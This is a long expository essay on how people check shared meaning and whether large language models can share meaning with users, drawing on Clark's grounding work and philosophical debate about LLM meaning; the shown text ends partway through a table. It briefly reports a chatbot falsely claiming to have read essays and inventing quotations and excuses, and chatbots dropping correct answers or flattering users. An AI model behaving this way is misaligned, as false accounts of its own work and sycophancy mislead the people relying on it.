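# Evidence That a Person and an AI System Share Meaning

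## What shared meaning is and how people check for it

Two parties share meaning when they interpret a message the same way, closely enough for what they are doing, and can tell when they do not. People do this with one another so often that they rarely notice the effort. It is harder to judge whether a person and an AI system can do it. Systems built on large language models, which learn to continue text from vast amounts of it, reply fluently to almost anything, and they can do so even when they have interpreted a message quite differently from its sender. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers developed most of the relevant ideas before such systems existed, by asking how one person becomes satisfied that another has understood.

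For example, when told that Wednesday's meeting has been "moved forward two days", some English speakers expect it on Monday and others on Friday. The answer depends on how they picture time. If they picture themselves travelling towards the future, forward means later, so the meeting is on Friday (the "Moving Ego" reading). If they picture events travelling towards them, forward means earlier, so the meeting is on Monday (the "Moving Time" reading). Much of the research on this sentence builds on a 1998 study by McGlone and Harding, which Feist and Duffy (2015) describe in *Moving beyond Next Wednesday*. McGlone and Harding tried to influence the answers by first giving participants either Moving Ego sentences, such as "we passed the deadline two days ago", or Moving Time sentences, such as "the deadline passed two days ago".

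*Wednesday's Meeting Really Is on Friday* (Stickles and Lewis, 2018) pooled the control groups of earlier experiments and found a baseline preference for Friday, although researchers have often described people as evenly split when nothing favors either day. The preference was stronger when people heard the question than when they read it. *The effects of day of the week on temporal ambiguity resolution*, a study of 208 people, found that answers differed between those asked on a Monday and those asked on a Friday. The sender therefore cannot safely count on one reading. Nothing in the sentence warns the recipient either, since it is ordinary English and both readings fit the calendar, so two colleagues can each agree to the meeting and turn up four days apart.

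Every letter of the message arrived, so the transmission was perfect by the standards of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which engineers use to work out how much a telephone line or radio link can carry. Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) treats the basic problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Shannon called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem" because an engineer designing a channel does not know which message people will send, so the design has to work for every possible message. The amount of information depends on how many messages are possible and how probable each one is. Choosing one of N equally likely messages takes log₂ N bits, whatever the messages are about, so an office that only ever sends two notices, equally often, needs one bit for each. Warren Weaver, who wrote the book's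 introduction, separated this technical problem from two others: how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and how far the meaning received affects conduct in the intended way. The two colleagues have a problem of meaning, which becomes a problem of conduct on Monday morning.

### Common ground and its regress

The colleagues would have understood each other if their office always used "forward" for "earlier", and if each could count on the other to know it. This would have been part of their common ground, which is what two parties both know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. Herbert Clark, the psychologist behind much of the work described here, divides common ground into two kinds in his entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, such as dentists or San Franciscans. Personal common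 ground comes from experiences that particular people have shared, especially conversations.

The second half of the definition, about what each takes the other to know, is hard to spell out. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, give the example of a cinema, the Roxy, that is running a Marx Brothers festival. Ann wants to ask Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", meaning *Monkey Business*. The difficulty is in specifying what she must know for the question to work.

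- She must know that the film is *Monkey Business*. But suppose she and Bob read in the early newspaper that it was *A Day at the Races*, and she alone saw the later correction. Bob will think of the wrong film.
- She must therefore know that Bob knows. But suppose Bob saw the correction too, and Ann found his red circle around it, while Bob has no idea that she has seen it. He will assume that she still has the old film in mind.
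- She must therefore know that Bob knows that she knows. But suppose she marked the correction in blue pencil and then, unobserved, watched Bob find the mark. Bob does not realise that she saw him, so he may suppose that she thinks he is still going by the early edition.

For each new condition, one can construct a story in which it holds and Ann's question still fails. Clark and Marshall conclude that Ann seems to need an infinite list of conditions. Checking each would take some time, however little, yet people produce phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" in a second or two.

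Even if people checked only the first few conditions, they would have many propositions to consider. In Clark's OECS entry, four levels of "each knows that each knows" come to 30 separate propositions for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), 340 for four people, and more than 11,000 for a guide and nine tourists. Clark and Marshall add that children of six to eight often use phrases like "the dog" appropriately, though in one study they cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe someone thinking about another person's thoughts about the first person's thoughts. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because the study required children to talk about thoughts explicitly. Their better argument is that the same evidence can support every condition. Ann's most likely reason for believing that Bob knows that she knows is that the two of them looked at the correction together. That fact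 supports the third, fourth and four-hundredth conditions equally well, so she has no reason to go through them one by one.

Clark and Marshall call the resulting shortcuts co-presence heuristics. Their model case is two people at a table with a candle between them, each seeing the candle and seeing the other look at it. If each assumes that the other is attending, is doing so at the same time, and is rational enough to draw the same conclusions, then either could derive any number of levels of the regress, but neither needs to. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they state a finite requirement. Two people mutually know a proposition if some state of affairs, called the basis, meets three conditions: both have reason to believe that the basis holds, it indicates to both that each has reason to believe this, and it indicates to both that the proposition is true.

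Bases differ in how much a person must assume to use them. Seeing something together requires the fewest assumptions. Hearing it mentioned (linguistic co-presence) requires more, because the speaker must also assume that the listener understood the words and can recall them. Belonging to the same community requires a different type of assumption: that both people belong, that both know this, and that everyone in the group knows the fact.

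In a typed conversation with an AI system, the transcript is usually the main basis for common ground, which makes it a case of linguistic co-presence. The person and the system both have the words, but inferring common ground from them requires assuming that the other party understood them, which is what is in doubt.

Human speakers, too, assume less shared meaning with someone who only heard a conversation than with someone who took part in it, even silently. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had people describe unusual figures to one partner and then to another. The descriptions became shorter with the first partner and stayed short with the second if that partner had been a silent participant in the first conversation. If the second partner had only heard that conversation, speakers treated them much like a newcomer. An AI system that receives the log of an earlier meeting is arguably in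 the same position as the partner who only heard the conversation, however much it can extract from the log.

Clark's OECS entry gives related reasons for doubt about chatbots. They have no biography to share and belong to no community except English speakers, so a physicist will wonder whether one can talk about leptons. The point about knowledge has dated, since current systems can discuss leptons at length, but people still have trouble inferring what a system knows. When they learn that a stranger is a physicist, they can guess roughly what the stranger knows and where that knowledge stops, but no comparable label lets them guess the limits of a system's knowledge.

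### Presenting and accepting

Common ground also has to grow as a conversation goes on. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue from recordings of everyday British talk that speaker and listener add to it together, whereas many theories assume that the speaker need only utter the right sentence. They describe each contribution as having two phases. In the presentation phase, A puts forward an utterance, assuming that if B responds with strong enough evidence, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives such evidence, assuming that A, once aware of it, will also believe that B has understood. Establishing that the listener has understood is called conversational grounding.

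In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks how much Norman "gets off", meaning time off work. The other man says "pardon", so the first repeats the question. The second replies "oh, only Friday and Monday", the first murmurs "m", and they move on. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener may be in: not noticing that anyone spoke (state 0), noticing but not hearing properly (state 1), hearing the words correctly (state 2), and understanding what the speaker meant (state 3). "Pardon" signals state 1. With "oh", the second man claims to have reached state 3, and his answer lets the questioner test that claim. If he had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the questioner would have seen that he had misunderstood and could have corrected him. Such a correction is one form of repair, the steps people take to deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding.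 Instead, the questioner accepts the answer, and only then can both men conclude that he succeeded in asking his question.

The model requires positive evidence, so the absence of complaint is not enough. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, observe that people who watched only for signs of trouble would accept much that they had little reason to accept. In the example of the moved meeting, no sign of trouble appears until somebody is missing from the room.

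According to Clark and Schaefer, people expect weaker evidence of understanding at each step, so the demand for positive evidence doesn't start a second regress in which every acknowledgment needs another. For example, one person gives a library number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. The first says "yes", the other says thank you, and nobody acknowledges the thanks.

They list five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column below applies each to the message about the meeting.

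| Kind of evidence | What the listener does | Response to "moved forward two days" |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Carries on attending, with no sign of trouble | Keeps reading |
| Relevant next contribution | Begins the turn that would properly come next | "Shall I bring the budget?" |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" | "OK" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean | "So we're meeting on Friday" |
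| Display | Repeats the speaker's words verbatim | "Moved forward two days" |

Clark and Schaefer say only that the list runs "roughly" in this order, and the ranking looks doubtful in the middle. They place an "uh huh" above a relevant answer, though an "uh huh" only claims understanding. By their own account, a relevant answer shows that the listener saw no need to ask for a repeat, recognised a question as a question, and took it to be about a particular thing.

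Ranking display highest is harder to defend. In the table, only the demonstration would let the sender catch a wrong reading. The verbatim repeat is equally natural from someone expecting Monday and someone expecting Friday. The ranking makes more sense in speech, where listeners mishear, and for content where the exact words matter most. Clark and Brennan discuss display as a way to handle such content, along with spelling names aloud. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. A repeat is strong evidence of state 2, which is almost all the understanding a telephone number requires, but most sentences require more.

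An AI system that receives typed text has the exact words in its input and can reproduce nonsense as easily as a sentence. It is about as likely to repeat a message verbatim when it has misunderstood it as when it has understood it, so the repetition is very weak evidence of understanding. The same is true of a person who can copy and paste. Verbatim display can still reveal that a message to a machine was cut off halfway, that a spoken word was transcribed wrongly or that a digit was dropped from an account number.

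Ranking demonstration highest instead is an improvement, provided the response would have been different if the listener had misunderstood. A paraphrase such as "The meeting has been brought forward by a couple of days" may not expose a misunderstanding, because a sender who meant Friday may well read straight past it. An ordinary next turn can be stronger evidence than a paraphrase. "Then I'll finish the slides this weekend" shows that the listener expects the meeting on Monday, without restating anything.

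Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) reach a similar position from system design in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. They warn that a language model can perform what look like acts of grounding through repetition, or by sticking to the same words, without any shared plan or goal. They therefore had people solve a puzzle jointly with GPT-4.1 (since superseded), so that evidence of common ground would have to come from coordinated action. Their warning is not an estimate of how often a model's acknowledgements are empty.

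### How much checking is enough

Clark and Brennan say that people aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They call this the grounding criterion. People need more evidence of understanding when more is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines Don arranging to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it matters little when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood. Even a real difference in interpretation can be harmless for some purposes. If Wednesday's meeting has been moved "forward", a colleague who only wants the room that day just needs to know that the meeting is no longer on Wednesday, but the people attending need to know whether "forward" means earlier or later. A claim that two parties share meaning is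 therefore incomplete unless it specifies the purpose.

Two parties to the same exchange may also apply different criteria for understanding. Clark and Brennan give the example of a father teaching a five-year-old boy to work a machine. The father keeps testing him long after the boy is satisfied that he has understood.

How people reach the criterion depends on the effort it takes. An older principle held that speakers should put in no more effort than they need to produce an utterance the listener will readily understand. Clark and Brennan replace it with the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that participants try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. This explains why people often say something imperfect and let the listener help, since a small check takes less work than a long search for the perfect phrase. A speaker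 unsure of a name offers it with a questioning tone and waits for a nod. Someone giving an address breaks it into pieces and pauses after each. Sometimes a little extra work by the speaker reduces the total, as when the sender of a message adds "to Friday" and avoids a further exchange of messages.

The medium determines how much effort each technique takes. Clark and Brennan name eight properties that a medium may have, including whether the parties can see and hear each other, whether they can send and receive at once, and whether a message stays available for review. They also list eleven "costs" that vary with these properties, including the effort of composing a message, understanding it, changing speakers and repairing a fault.

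Small checks of understanding take little effort in speech. A listener can say "okay" at exactly the point it applies to, and the speaker hears it without stopping. A typed "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt, so people who are typing acknowledge less and try to do more in each turn.

In most text chat with an AI system, the person sends a complete message and gets no sign of how the system is interpreting it until the reply begins. However, the person can revise the message before sending it and reread the transcript later. Poelitz and colleagues note that the turn-by-turn structure can delay the discovery of an error, which may by then have spread through several replies. They also list overly long responses among the patterns that earlier research found harmful to grounding. Length matters under the principle of least collaborative effort because the work of both parties counts. A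 model can write a page of careful restatement with little effort, but the person still has to read it.

With a shared view, checking can take almost no effort, because the listener's actions give the speaker direct evidence of what the listener understood. In an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the IRCS Workshop on Prosody in Natural Speech* (1992), pairs in adjoining cubicles worked from identical maps on their screens. In each of 80 trials, one partner described a location and the other moved a car icon to it. The describer could see the partner's icon in half the trials and had to rely on talk alone in the rest. Later studies reviewed by Poelitz and colleagues found that when the shared view shrank, pairs talked more and took longer to finish.

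How much a view helps depends mostly on what it shows. A view of the work tends to help more than a view of the partner's face. In a remote bicycle-repair task, a video link gave no significant gain over sound alone, though working side by side did. A calendar open in front of both colleagues would have been enough for them, because when one dragged the meeting to Friday, the other would have seen at once which direction "forward" meant.

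### Two senses of grounding

The word "grounding" has a second use in writing about AI, which is easily confused with the first. Symbol grounding is the link between a word and the things in the world it stands for. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, introduces it by asking students what "red" means. They offer wavelengths of light or the codes that computers use for colours, but a small child can easily pick out red things without knowing any of this. Kennington argues that people learn the word by experiencing the things it applies to. Approaches that build this link into a machine are called grounded semantics. Language models belong instead to the tradition of distributional semantics, which works from the words that appear around a given word in text.

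Conversational grounding is something two parties do, utterance by utterance, while symbol grounding concerns how one party's words connect to the world, whether or not anyone else is present. Either can fail while the other succeeds. Both colleagues know what a Friday is, but they still misunderstood each other about the meeting. A person blind from birth has never seen red, but can agree with a sighted friend that "the red one" is the thicker of two folders, and can then hand over the right folder every time.

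The same holds for an AI system. Kennington thinks nobody should dismiss doubts about whether its words connect to the world as a person's do, but those doubts don't settle whether it can establish with a user which folder, file or day the user meant. If it can, that still doesn't show that "red" means to the system what it means to someone who has seen the color.

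## Deciding what is being claimed about the AI system

Suppose a person types "Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days, please update my calendar", and an AI assistant replies "Your meeting is now on Friday." If the person says "We understand each other", they could be making any of four claims.

- The reply means something in English. It states that the meeting is on Friday, and it is true or false like any other English sentence. This is a claim of public meaning.
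- The person and the assistant reliably take messages the same way. When this person writes "forward", the calendar entry lands on the day they had in mind, and most of their other exchanges go equally well. This is a claim of matching interpretation.
- Each tracks whether the other has understood. If the person had meant Monday, one of the two would notice from what the other did next, and they would sort it out. This is a claim of mutual tracking.
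- The assistant itself means something by the reply. It is telling the person that the meeting is on Friday, as a human secretary would be. This is a claim of speaker meaning.

Shared meaning consists of matching interpretation and mutual tracking. Public meaning is a weaker claim, and speaker meaning is a stronger one. Much of the confusion comes from arguing for one claim and concluding another, as when someone argues that an AI system has no mind and concludes that it cannot have understood which day they meant.

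Each claim requires more of the system than the one before, though a stronger claim can sometimes be true when a weaker one is false. Someone writing a private diary means what they write but has no reader to keep track of. Two people who share little language may misread each other constantly and still notice nearly every misreading.

### Whether the output means anything in English

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied "I am actually reading them—every word", then attributed lines to her that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use this conversation to argue that chatbot output has public meaning. Calling the reply false presupposes that it means something,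 as does complaining that a chatbot has made up a source.

An influential tradition in philosophy, going back to Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning", points the other way. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* sets out Grice's account of what it is for a speaker to mean something. The speaker must intend three things: that the audience form some belief or response, that the audience recognise this intention, and that recognising it be part of why they respond. Someone who shouts "Fire!" to clear a theatre has all three intentions, but someone who shouts it because of a nervous tic has none of them, even if everybody runs.

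Grice hoped to explain the meaning of words in the same terms, and later philosophers held that the speaker's intentions determine even which word a person has used. Stone and Stojnić describe the resulting puzzle as three statements that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, talk is meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind it, and chatbots have no such intentions.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects the first statement. It argues that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right kinds of intention, and that large language models (LLMs) cannot have such intentions.

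Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention decided which "bat" it was. They find the same dependence on intention in pronouns ("Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses") and in words such as "tall", which needs a comparison group. They then extend the point to all words. They argue that marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and could be used by infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to tie them to the conventions of English. The intention need not be a conscious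 thought, and it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case against LLMs on how the systems work. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and gives each a number. The string "bat" gets the same vector (the list of numbers the model computes with) whether the writer meant the animal or a baseball bat. Training then rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything inside it registers that its data are language.

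The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. In the networks behind current LLMs, a mechanism called attention recalculates each token's vector from the surrounding text, so "bat" gets a different vector near "cave" than near "wicket". Stone and Stojnić cite studies of BERT, an early language model, as evidence that such vectors separate the senses of a word. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that nothing inside an LLM could do the job that Sita's concept does, though it doesn't show that an LLM has intentions.

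The premise about intentions has trouble with slips of the tongue. Stone and Stojnić imagine a quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false. In another example, a doctor means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In both cases the words have a meaning that the speaker did not intend.

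Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word's identity depends on which entry in the speaker's mental dictionary produced it, and on the history that links this entry to the word's origin. This explains both the quiz and Sita's case, since the entry for the animal produced her "bat". They argue that LLMs also acquire and select words through a process with the right history, and compare LLMs to a chess program, whose outputs are real moves although the program does not intend to follow the rules.

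Stone and Stojnić hold that rules of discourse fix what a pronoun refers to once the relation between the clauses is settled. Their account is less convincing for sentences that stay ambiguous in context. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is listing what happened to Stanley. When the context doesn't settle which relation holds, it is unclear what in a chatbot would. Such an output may have no single meaning, but that would be far from making all of a chatbot's outputs meaningless.

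### Borrowing reference from a community

A different defence of public meaning starts from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His one substantial belief fits Gödel, but the name "Peano" in his message refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would not be about anybody.

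Neither an LLM nor Luke has any experience of Peano, and the text the LLM learned from has the same history as the sentence Luke read. So the question for Mandelkern and Linzen is whether the model counts as part of the community. They think it looks much closer to Luke than to the ants, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it helps. They appeal to Saul Kripke, one of its founders, who held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to name a pet aardvark that is no longer talking about the emperor. The example shows that a new intention can break the link between a name and what it refers to, but not that an intention is needed to maintain the link when nobody is trying to break it. Mandelkern and Linzen add that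 if reference does require an intention, it must be simple enough for a small child to have, and they leave open whether a model could have one.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, first published in 2021, Cappelen and Dever (2024) do not appeal to intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the proposal, a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training text, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This objection assumes one internal state per name, so the point about attention weakens it too. Their better objection is that everything has causes, and most effects do not represent their causes. A footprint, for example, is not a statement about a foot. A causal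 history needs to be combined with some account of how the word is used.

Inferential accounts tie a word's meaning to its part in reasoning. The standard example is "and". On these accounts, anyone disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B, and each of A and B from "A and B", means conjunction by "and". Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this kind of account to defend LLMs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical AND gate has the same pattern, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, yet the ones and zeros could just as well stand for bright and dim lamps. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express something that can be true or false, which is the point in dispute.

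The reply works against accounts that consider only relations inside the system, but Leighton considers the public role of the output. When a chatbot produces "The capital of France is Paris", users can infer that Paris is in France, rule out Lyon, and challenge the sentence if they think it wrong. An AND gate's output has no such role. However, people do most of the inferring and challenging, so Leighton's version supports the claim that the output has public meaning without showing that the system is a speaker.

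Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why LLM outputs are so useful if they mean nothing. They appeal to "ersatz meaning", which readers create by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text and interpreting it on that basis. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and an LLM answers that a bat can, the reader can sensibly take "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading makes the answer relevant and probably true. A reader who believes the text has public meaning would interpret it the same way.

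The two sides therefore disagree about very little that a user could observe. On balance the case for public meaning is better, because it accounts for slips and the technical argument against it is partly mistaken. But Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" and allow that a program that merely stitched together and paraphrased retrieved passages would clear it. Such a program could produce "Your meeting is now on Friday" for a user who meant Monday, and the sentence would still be good English.

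### Whether the two interpretations match

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system cannot learn to interpret language from text alone. They treat meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey, and understanding as recovering i from e. English also has a set C of pairs (e, s), which link each expression to its standing meaning s. In their view, a system that has seen only expressions cannot learn either set of pairs.

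They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and by tapping the cable it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she gives the reply its meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and A, who has only some sticks, asks how to defend herself. The octopus cannot help, since it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

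This has proved a poor forecast of what AI systems can do. Chatbots now give sensible answers about bears and sticks, and they can usually work out what a short, unfamiliar program will do, which Bender and Koller also thought was out of reach for a model trained only on code. Their argument, however, was about systems trained only to predict text. They allowed that photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or even the tests that programmers write alongside their code could supply part of what such training lacks. Developers now train most leading systems on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the argument neither rules out that these systems understand nor is refuted by their success.

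Bender and Koller also thought that if translation software trained without any paired sentences became accurate, one option would be to conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who draws that kind of conclusion each time a system succeeds has turned a claim about ability into a definition, and matching interpretation is a claim about ability. The octopus's reply to the catapult message, "Cool idea, great job!", is still a useful warning. It would suit almost anything A might have sent, so it is no evidence that the octopus took her message as she meant it.

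Even a very specific reply leaves some room for doubt. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist meeting speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean attached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist can't settle the matter by pointing, or by asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one, because the linguist first has to translate "same" and can adjust that translation to suit any of the three meanings. Quine's conclusion, known as the indeterminacy of translation, was that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say while conflicting with each other, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

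The problem applies just as much between two English speakers, so it can't be a special objection to machines. Similarly, the firing of neurons, if one considers only its pattern, is open to infinitely many interpretations, just as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say an LLM's vectors are. They would answer that a person's concepts fix the interpretation, but they would then need to say what fixes the concepts, and why a machine could not have that too.

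*What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2003) tells a story in which people interpreted the same conversation differently without noticing. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn overheard some chemists puzzling over the structure of a molecule and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. He told them the solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it in terms of chemistry. As long as two interpretations have the same structure, nothing in the conversation will expose the difference, and Rapaport argues that the difference then has no practical importance.

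That is right for differences that could never affect what anyone does, but it is risky to assume the same of differences that haven't shown up yet. The two colleagues whose meeting moved "forward" also agreed on every word, yet they went to the same room on different days because they interpreted the word differently. No behaviour could show whether someone means rabbits or rabbit stages, but asking each colleague to mark the meeting on a calendar would immediately show whether they mean Monday or Friday. Evidence for matching interpretation therefore has to come from cases where the readings that someone might actually adopt lead to different actions. Such evidence can rule out those readings one by one, but it can never leave only one logically possible reading.

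### Adjusting to the speaker

Donald Davidson started from much the same position as Quine's linguist and asked how interpretation succeeds. An interpreter who doesn't know what a speaker's words mean can't easily tell what the speaker believes, and can't work out what the words mean without some idea of those beliefs. Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) proposes that the interpreter assume the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in plain view, and prefer interpretations that fit this assumption. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation might satisfy it.

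Davidson's later essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says this when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Listeners understand her, although no dictionary gives her words those meanings. He explains this with two "theories", or ways of interpreting a speaker. The listener's prior theory is how they were prepared to interpret her before she spoke, and their passing theory is how they interpret her on this occasion. The speaker's passing theory is the one she intends the listener to use. Communication succeeds when the two passing theories agree, whether or not the prior theories did.

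Davidson would disagree with Stone and Stojnić about what Mrs Malaprop's words mean. Davidson takes "epitaphs" to mean epithets when she says it, because she intends that meaning and her listeners accept it. Stone and Stojnić hold that a word used by mistake keeps its ordinary public meaning. The dispute hardly matters for matching interpretation, because on either view a listener who thinks of epithets has understood her.

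Davidson's account suggests testing whether an AI system can follow a user who departs from the general use of a word. A system that knows only the general use has something like a prior theory and will misunderstand that user. Mrs Malaprop's own line would be a poor test, because any large model's training text probably includes discussion of it. A better test would be to have a user call the draft budget "the forecast" all morning and then ask the assistant to delete the forecast.

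Under his principle of charity, people make sense of what they hear by assuming that it is reasonable, as A did with the octopus. This also makes a chatbot harder to judge from within a conversation, because a more charitable person is less likely to notice a mismatch in meaning. If a person can make good sense of every reply, that is evidence of the person's skill at interpreting, but it is only weak evidence of how the system interpreted the person.

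Rapaport thinks that interpretations never match exactly, even between people. In his view, a word's meaning for someone is its place in their whole network of concepts and beliefs, and no two people have the same network. He discusses an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, in which a physicist warns her young child about electricity. The warning works even though she connects the word with an enormous body of theory and the child may connect it only with shocks.

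According to Rapaport, people manage to communicate because they can ignore small misunderstandings and reduce larger ones by negotiation. Each person forms a hypothesis about what the other means and tests it by asking a question, or by saying something and checking whether the response is as expected. They then revise the hypothesis if necessary and learn from the result. They can stop once they reach the grounding criterion.

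If Rapaport is right, large differences between an AI system's concepts and a person's need not count against shared meaning. The ability to find and reduce those differences then matters more, so mutual tracking is the more informative claim. He supposes, somewhat optimistically, that the need for negotiation will become evident when differences have practical effects. It can become evident too late, as it did for the two colleagues.

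Negotiation also requires each party to have an interpretation to compare. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which chatbots often retreated from correct answers when users challenged them. An assistant that changes "Friday" to "Monday" whenever the user sounds annoyed will end up agreeing with the user, whatever the user meant. Better evidence would be an assistant that asks questions when a message is ambiguous and otherwise continues with the task, or one that corrects a user who is content but has misunderstood the assistant. The person also has to notice when the system has gone wrong.

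Leighton argues that LLMs respond to the norms of conversation, by adjusting and repairing when challenged, but don't own them, which would mean treating what they say as a commitment for which others can hold them responsible. Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT shows why the outward form of repair isn't enough to establish even that LLMs respond to these norms. When she objected, ChatGPT apologised and explained that it could usually read essays on one website but not on another, although it had read neither.

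### Whether the system itself means it

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the strongest claim, that LLMs such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the observation that these systems answer questions and make suggestions, and they reject arguments of the form "it is just an X", where X is a low-level description such as "token predictor".

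A low-level description of an AI system doesn't settle what the system intends. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if an LLM intends anything, it intends to predict the next token, because training rewards this. But a system can aim at something other than what the process that produced it selected for. Natural selection rewarded people for leaving descendants, yet someone who asks for the salt isn't doing so with the intention of leaving descendants.

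The observations that Cappelen and Dever start from are also open to question. "It answered my question" may report only that a sentence appeared whose public meaning fit the question. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never say what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT. One reason to doubt that it has such intentions, they argue, is that developers tune chatbots to produce text that human raters prefer, and nothing guarantees that this favours conveying one content over another. They imagine a flattering chatbot whose user asks which of P and Q is right and adds "I think it's P". It answers "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. The chatbot says "yes" because raters like the word, and means nothing by it.

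This example suggests that if a system means that the meeting is on Friday, that content should explain its reply, and the exact wording should be incidental. The system should be able to rephrase the point if the user hasn't understood, and should have no reason to make the point if the user plainly knows it already. Ideally, researchers would also find a state inside the system that represents the content, and show that changing the state changes what the system tries to convey. Behaviour alone is weaker evidence here than it is for matching interpretation, since a system could learn each of these habits from examples of people doing the same.

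How much evidence is enough depends on how complex an intention communication requires. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie is communicating, but is unlikely to intend that a parent recognise the child's intention and respond partly because of it. If Grice's conditions exclude toddlers, they are too strict as a test for machines. A lighter standard may be easier for a machine to meet, but meeting it would show less. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over LLMs' abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and better test results alone seem unlikely to end this one.

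People can also easily mistake somebody else's intention for the system's. If a manager asks a chatbot to draft an email, then reads it and sends it, the manager means what the email says, whether or not the chatbot means anything.

For most purposes, a user doesn't need to settle the question of speaker meaning. A person who wants the right day in the calendar needs matching interpretation, and mutual tracking for when interpretations don't match. The table shows which observations bear on each claim.

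| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public meaning: the output means something in English | The words come from a process with the right links to how English speakers use them; readers can call the output true or false | The string arose by accident, like the ants' trail; nothing settles which of two readings an ambiguous output has |
| Matching interpretation: both reliably take messages the same way | Over many messages, the system acts as the person meant in cases where another plausible reading would have led to a different action | Actions that fit a different reading; success only with replies that would suit any reading |
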